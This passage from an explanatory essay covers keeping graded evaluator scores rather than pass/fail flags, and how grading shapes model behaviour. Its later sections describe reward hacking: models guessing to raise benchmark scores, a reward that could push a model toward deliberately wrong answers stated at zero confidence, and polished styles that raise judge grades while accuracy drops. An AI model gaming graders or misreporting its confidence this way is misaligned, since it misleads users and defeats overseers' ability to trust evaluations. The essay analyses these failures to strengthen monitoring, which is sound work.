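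Improving an evaluator changes its results too. The blog post compares two versions of Intent Resolution with the judgements of human experts. The second version agreed with the experts 75.7% of the time, up from 66.0%. Its precision rose from 61.6% to 90.5%, while its recall fell from 83.3% to 62.2%. Recall divided by precision gives the number of positive verdicts for each case the experts considered positive. If both versions graded the same outputs, the first would therefore return about 135 positive verdicts for every 100 such cases, and the second about 69. Anyone who saw only the flags could mistake this drop for a change in the agent.

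To separate the two causes, an auditor needs to grade old and new outputs with the same judge. Suppose the old judge passed 92% of the store's answers in March, and a new judge passes 84% in September. The auditor runs the new judge on the March answers, and it passes 85%. The change of judge therefore accounts for seven of the eight points, and the change in answers for one. With 200 answers in each test, a one-point difference is well within the noise, so there is no good evidence that the assistant got worse. This test requires the text of the March answers, but not their scores.

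Records also have to identify the judge precisely. OpenAI advises developers to use its moderation scores for logging and audit trails, and warns that rules based on those scores may need recalibration when it upgrades the model. But its sample record names the model only as "omni-moderation-latest", which would stay the same after an upgrade. A dated name is more useful because an auditor can look up how that version performed. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports one version's area under the precision-recall curve for each category, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment. An auditor who knows that this version produced a flag for threatening harassment has reason to treat it with more caution than a flag for sexual content.

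### What the rules require

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific contents, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention evaluation scores. Separate rules on technical documentation call for test logs and signed, dated test reports, but don't specify a score for each output.

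These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed above. The whole Act will apply in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated in October 2026. A shop assistant that answers questions about returns wouldn't normally count as high-risk. For high-risk systems, developers and regulators will have to work out whether a log of flags is enough to identify a risk. It may not be, because scores can drift towards the threshold without changing any flags.

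In its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organisations to document their test sets, metrics and testing tools. A company that follows the framework should have a record of its judge and probably its threshold, but could still discard the individual scores.

### Reasons, storage and privacy

Some teams might prefer a flag with a written reason to a score, because a person can check a reason. If a gardener thinks the advice about roses is fine, a statement that it lacks important details gives her a specific claim to dispute, which a 2 out of 5 doesn't. For the refund answer, the reason might be that the policy doesn't mention when the money will arrive, which an auditor could confirm in seconds. A company that could keep only one would often find the reason more useful than the score for investigating a single complaint.

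Reasons are less useful than scores for finding patterns. An auditor can count how many answers scored 3, but she can't easily sort thousands of written reasons by how serious the problems are. Some reasons add nothing to the flag, like Microsoft's sample "Agent followed system instructions correctly". A convincing reason also may not match the verdict, as when the judges in *QEDBENCH* found serious flaws in proofs and passed them anyway. A company can keep both the score and the reason, since Intent Resolution already returns both.

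Storage costs too little to justify dropping scores. A million scores take up about 8 megabytes at eight bytes each. A million reasons as long as the one about roses, roughly 200 characters, take up about 200 megabytes, and a million conversations of 4,000 characters take up 4 gigabytes. Reasons also cost money to generate. When Microsoft added reasons to five evaluators in 2024, it had to allow the judge up to 800 tokens for four of the evaluators and 1,600 for the fifth.

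Privacy is a stronger objection, though it applies mainly to the text. A shopper's question may contain her name, her address or a medical reason for returning something. One reason kaiqi gives for using judge models is that human raters see customers' data, and an auditor who reads old conversations sees it too. The store could remove names before saving the text, delete the text after a fixed period, or keep the full text only for a random sample and for answers near the threshold. It could also replace raters' names with code numbers. It can keep scores for longer, because a 4 reveals little about a shopper once it is no longer linked to her account. Nobody can regrade an answer with a new judge after its text is deleted, so the store should permanently keep a set of invented or anonymised test questions, with the assistant's answers, for regrading.

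### A minimal record

A record doesn't need to be long to answer most of the auditor's questions. For the refund answer, it could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Output | Answer 117, with the question and the source passage; delete the text after 12 months |
| Date | 3 March 2026 |
| Property | Groundedness, version 3 of the grading instructions |
| Judge | Dated name of the model, its settings and the version of the evaluation software |
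| Status | Completed |
| Individual ratings | 4, 4 and 3, from three runs of the judge |
| Score | 4 (the median), on a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 is best |
| Threshold | Pass at 3 or above |
| Flag | Pass |
| Reason | The policy doesn't mention when the money will arrive |

With this record, the auditor could see that the judge had identified the unsupported five-day promise and that the store's threshold had allowed it to pass.

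## Effects on release decisions, guessing and training

A good argument for keeping only pass/fail flags is that they serve yes/no decisions. A company has to decide whether to release a new version of its assistant, whether to send an answer and whether to retrain a model. Even if it measures quality on a finer scale, it eventually has to set a cutoff.

The argument is right about that last step. It is also wise to set the threshold in advance, because a team eager to launch could otherwise lower it after seeing the results. But a company can do this and still keep the scores, which can't be recovered from the flags. Anyone who has a score and the threshold can work out the flag.

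### One score, several decisions

Companies often use the same measurement for more than one decision. Suppose the ten calibrated scores from the earlier sections (0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.80 and 0.90) are typical of the store's answers, and the store has three things to decide:

- **Which answers to block.** Missing an unsupported claim costs four times as much as a needless rewrite, so under the cost-based rule the store blocks answers that score 0.2 or more.
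- **Which answers to use in training as examples of bad answers.** A good answer in this set would teach the model to avoid good answers. Leaving out a bad one does little harm, because more will turn up. The store takes only answers that score 0.8 or more.
- **Whether to release this version.** The store's limit is 30% bad answers.

If the store keeps only the flags it used for blocking, it has seven "bad" examples to train on, and nearly half of them are probably good. If it keeps only the stricter flags, which mark two answers, and uses them for blocking, about two bad answers in every ten will reach shoppers. Counting the flags gives a rate of bad answers of either 70% or 20%, depending on which flags were kept, while the estimate from the scores is 40%. A store that relied on the 20% when deciding whether to release would release a version that exceeds its own limit.

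A flag is enough when a company will use it for only one decision and the costs won't change. Even then, the decision may have more than two options. Google made Gemini 4 Carbon available to selected users first, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The store could likewise try a doubtful version on a few shoppers.

Measurements also affect the models. When a release depends on a pass rate, developers have a reason to build models that pass more often, and guessing is one way to do that.

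### Why right/wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing when they don't know the answer, partly because of how people grade them. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess that has probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is more than 0 however small p is. For example, a model that guesses birthdays at random has a 1 in 365 chance of getting each one right. Over 365 such questions, it would get one right and 364 wrong on average, and so would be expected to outscore a model that always answered "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that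 refusing to answer never gives a model the highest expected score under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

Here are two models with the same knowledge on a test of 100 questions. Both know the answers to 60, and one of them guesses the rest and gets a quarter of those right:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right/wrong score | Score if an error costs 1 point |
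|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guessing model | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |

A pass/fail record would show 40 fails for the cautious model and 30 for the guessing one, without showing that the cautious model never misled anyone.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a judge model rate answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains an invented claim. More grades therefore don't stop guessing unless a wrong answer scores lower than no answer.

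### Choosing the penalty

The proposed remedy is to pick a confidence level t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each error, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know". Answering is worthwhile on average if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above t:

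| Confidence level t | Penalty for an error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would pay above 67%.)

Exams like India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state the penalty in the question, as those exams did in their instructions. If a test hides the penalty, cautious models do better than bold ones only when the penalty is high. If the test states it, one model could do best at every penalty level by answering fewer questions as the penalty rises. Evaluators can compare a model's right and wrong answers at several levels to check whether it adjusts this way.

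They also want these penalties in the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software. Separate hallucination tests already exist, but a developer who competes on the main benchmarks will still get lower scores by building a model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

### How much current models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, does penalise errors. Its net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, with no penalty for refusing. This matches a confidence level of 0.5, because a guess raises the score on average only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, which measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have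 declined.

In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's newer flagship therefore guessed more than GPT-6 Astra. On an earlier version of the test, however, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra.

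The published figures are detailed enough to estimate how four models would score under heavier penalties. The last two columns below are approximate, because they magnify the rounding in the published numbers:

| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Net score, penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
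| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the most right answers and the best net score at a penalty of 1, even though it guesses wrongly on more than half of the questions it can't answer. At a penalty of 3, it is about level with the two Gemini models. At a penalty of 9, Argon comes first despite having the fewest right answers of the four. The models answered under one set of instructions, so the table shows how their current behaviour would score at each penalty. Fable might well decline more often if it were told the penalty was 9.

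A low hallucination rate on its own is weak evidence that a model is useful. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero and a net score of zero.

### Objections to penalties

Ideally, t would be chosen so that the penalty reflects the harm an error does in real use, but Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and the user. They accept that the chosen levels may be somewhat arbitrary. As the table shows, the choice can decide which model ranks first, so a benchmark should report the counts of right, wrong and declined answers and let readers apply their own penalty.

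Penalties suit some tasks better than others. Artificial Analysis (2025) agrees that grading without them encourages models to attempt everything, but adds that attempts that might fail can be useful, such as when a model writes a new software feature. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it doesn't work, whereas a shopper can't easily check a refund date. This counts against adding a steep penalty to SWE-bench, where the software's own tests catch many bad attempts.

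Right, wrong and "I don't know" are also too few categories for longer answers. Kalai and colleagues call this a "false trichotomy" in their own proposal, because a biography with one wrong date is better than one with twenty. Longer answers can also show doubt through hedging, an omitted detail or a question, and test designers have to decide how to score each of these.

It is harder to say how much guessing would fall if grading improved. The proof shows that right/wrong tests reward guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of today's guessing results from that reward. Part of it has another cause. Kalai and colleagues also argue that a model that has just finished its initial training on text will invent facts even if every text was accurate, because some facts follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect such a model to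 get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The two Gemini models show that a developer can reduce the rate to 4% or 11% while most benchmarks still reward guessing.

### Rewarding stated confidence

The same incentive is stronger in reinforcement learning, where a model answers many questions and the training process makes answers with higher rewards more likely. Developers commonly give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried a reward that also depends on how confident the model says it is. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

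reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, here applied to the model's confidence in its own answer.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.3, its average reward is 0.3 − (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.09. If it states 0.9, the average falls to −0.27. In general, a model that accurately reports an answer's chance p of being right gets an average reward of p², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that chance. A guess still gets a small positive reward on average, but only if the model states a low confidence in it. A product can then withhold answers below a confidence threshold that suits its users.

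Some similar rewards would encourage deliberate mistakes. If the reward were only −(q − c)², a model could get the maximum, 0, by giving an answer it knew was wrong with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues warn that large models trained on calibration alone might learn to do this. The original formula would have the same flaw if it used the logarithmic score, another standard measure, instead of the Brier score. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong one given with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

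They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
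|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right/wrong reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on right/wrong rewards was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, as one would expect if it claimed to be certain of nearly every answer. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Adding confidence to the reward removed most of the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point.

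Most of that gain came from the new reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

The advantage over a second model is less clear. On maths problems, both approaches had a calibration error of 0.10, and the second model's estimates had a slightly better Brier score (0.15 against 0.17). A version that first learned from worked examples of uncertainty analysis was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary training. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is also too high for product developers to treat the stated confidence as accurate. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward.

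This reward still uses a binary right/wrong label, which suits questions with an answer key. The improvement comes from adding a graded confidence to that label.

### Rewards from a judge

A reply's clarity or thoroughness can't be checked against an answer key, so developers use a judge model's verdicts as rewards. Cole cites Compute as Teacher, a method in which a judge model marks each of several criteria as met or not met, and the reward is the share met.

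Grades can help training simply by separating more answers. Damani and colleagues and Cole both use GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. Cole samples 16 answers per question. If a model passes a hard question 5% of the time, all 16 fail in 44% of cases. The model then learns nothing from that question if the only reward is pass/fail, but with grades it can still learn from the difference between a near miss and a hopeless answer. If the judge's grades are noisy, though, the model may be learning from the noise.

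Cole's theorem concerns a different problem, which is what changes in a model a set of pass/fail verdicts can hide. It treats each verdict as the result of comparing an unreported score with a pass mark. Now move every score towards the pass mark by the same proportion, or away from it. Cole calls this a stretch. If the pass mark is τ, a score S becomes

τ + d × (S − τ)

where d is any positive number. Because d is positive, no score crosses the pass mark and no verdict changes.

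Suppose the store's pass mark is 3 and d is 0.5. The table also shows what happens if the judge reports three grades, with "fully met" starting at 4.5:

| Score before | Score after | Flag before and after | Three grades, before | Three grades, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | Fail | Not met | Not met |
| 4 | 3.5 | Pass | Partly met | Partly met |
| 5 | 4 | Pass | Fully met | Partly met |
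| 5 | 4 | Pass | Fully met | Partly met |

The average score falls from 4 to 3.5 but the pass rate stays at 75%, so a pass/fail reward would treat the two sets of answers as equally good. It would neither push a model towards the worse set nor keep it away. If the store also rewarded short answers, training could strip useful details from the best replies until they only just passed, without lowering the pass/fail reward.

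### Why a third grade helps

If the unreported scores follow a normal curve, there are two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation, but the pass rate gives only one equation. For example, if 84% of answers score above the pass mark of 3, that mark lies one standard deviation below the mean. The mean could be 4 with a standard deviation of 1, or 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and many other pairs would also fit.

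A second threshold gives a second equation. With the first pair, 31% of answers score above 4.5, and with the second pair only 2% do. To solve for the curve in general, let z₁ and z₂ be the positions of the two thresholds in standard deviations from the mean, which the evaluator can read off from the share of answers below each one. Then

σ = (second threshold − first threshold) / (z₂ − z₁)

In the first case, this is (4.5 − 3) / (0.5 − (−1)) = 1. The mean follows from either threshold. Once both are fixed, only d = 1, meaning no stretch, leaves the grades unchanged.

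Cole proves this for any number of criteria judged together. Comparing which criteria pass or fail on the same answers doesn't reveal a stretch, because stretching doesn't change the correlations between scores. Each pass/fail criterion can hide its own stretch, so a longer checklist adds information but also more places where quality can change unnoticed. Using three grades for most criteria doesn't protect one that remains pass/fail.

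Under the normal-curve assumption, a fourth or fifth grade removes no further stretch, although it may expose other changes. Without the assumption, three grades still provide more information than two, but scores can move within a grade. The calculation also assumes fixed thresholds, so it gives the wrong answer if the judge's standard for "partly met" changes during training.

### Cole's tests

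Cole trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on maths problems from MATH and science problems from SciBench to see how visible a stretch would be in practice. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on seven criteria. In the pass/fail version, only a 1 counted as a pass, so the partial successes graded 0.5, about one grade in six, would have counted as failures.

Cole fitted the statistical model to 8,192 early answers from each subject, then stretched the fitted scores for one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, for 14 stretches across the two subjects. None of the stretches could be detected from pass/fail verdicts, as the theorem guarantees. With three grades, all 14 changed the distribution of grades, by a total variation distance of 0.02 to 0.11. A statistical test on 1,024 answers would catch even the stretch that was hardest to detect at least 96.5% of the time, with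 a 5% false-alarm rate.

That detection rate is a best case, because the test uses the exact distributions before and after the stretch, which a company monitoring its own training would have to estimate. The thresholds also drifted on both subjects, by more than five times what sampling noise would explain.

Cole also needed a description of ordinary improvement, so that a monitor could tell it from suspicious changes. Cole modelled it as a rise in a single underlying quality that lifts all the criteria together. This predicted the share of answers at each grade much better than assuming no change on MATH (an error of 0.119 against 0.322) and SciBench (0.076 against 0.314). It did worse on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations judged on four criteria (0.142 against 0.106). Cole suggests that medical tasks may be too varied for a single quality to describe, so that each criterion moves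 separately. The store's assistant might have the same problem, since an update could make its replies more polite without making them more accurate.

The stretches were artificial, and Cole didn't find one in ordinary training. Ten training runs with a reward that favoured presentation over soundness did change the verdicts in ways that the model of ordinary improvement couldn't explain. Four searches through collections of answers didn't find a harmful change that left no trace. The theorem therefore shows what pass/fail rewards could hide, but nobody yet knows how often this happens. Keeping a middle grade is still sensible for a developer whose judge already produces one, because it adds almost no work.

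### How graded rewards go wrong

Some changes can't be detected on any grading scale. Suppose a model learns a confident, well-organised style that makes a judge rate every criterion higher, and the criteria that depend most on overall quality rise the most. The grades then look exactly as they would if the answers had improved. Cole built an artificial pair of models like this. Their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points, but their grades had identical distributions over all 2,187 combinations of three grades on seven criteria, and continuous scores wouldn't have separated them either.

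Even without such careful construction, rewards can rise while quality falls. Cole cites several demonstrations, including work by Mahmoud and colleagues on rewards from checklists. In one of Cole's own searches, choosing a different mix of existing answers raised the reward by 3.1 points and lowered accuracy by 4.4. In another, picking the answer that a weak judge scored highest raised that judge's score by 0.16, while accuracy was only 0.5 points higher than with a matched random choice (95% interval −3.1 to 4.7). Selecting answers for presentation alone, however, raised accuracy by 5.7 points, presumably because the well-presented solutions also tended to be sound.

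For these failures, a finer scale matters less than a check that played no part in the training. Cole recommends testing against known correct answers kept out of training, using an independent judge, or having a person read the responses. Suppose the store trains its assistant on a judge's grades and the average grade rises from 3.9 to 4.4. People then check 200 answers from each version and find unsupported claims in 30 of the old answers and 29 of the new ones. Shoppers may like the new version better, but the store has no good evidence that it is more accurate.
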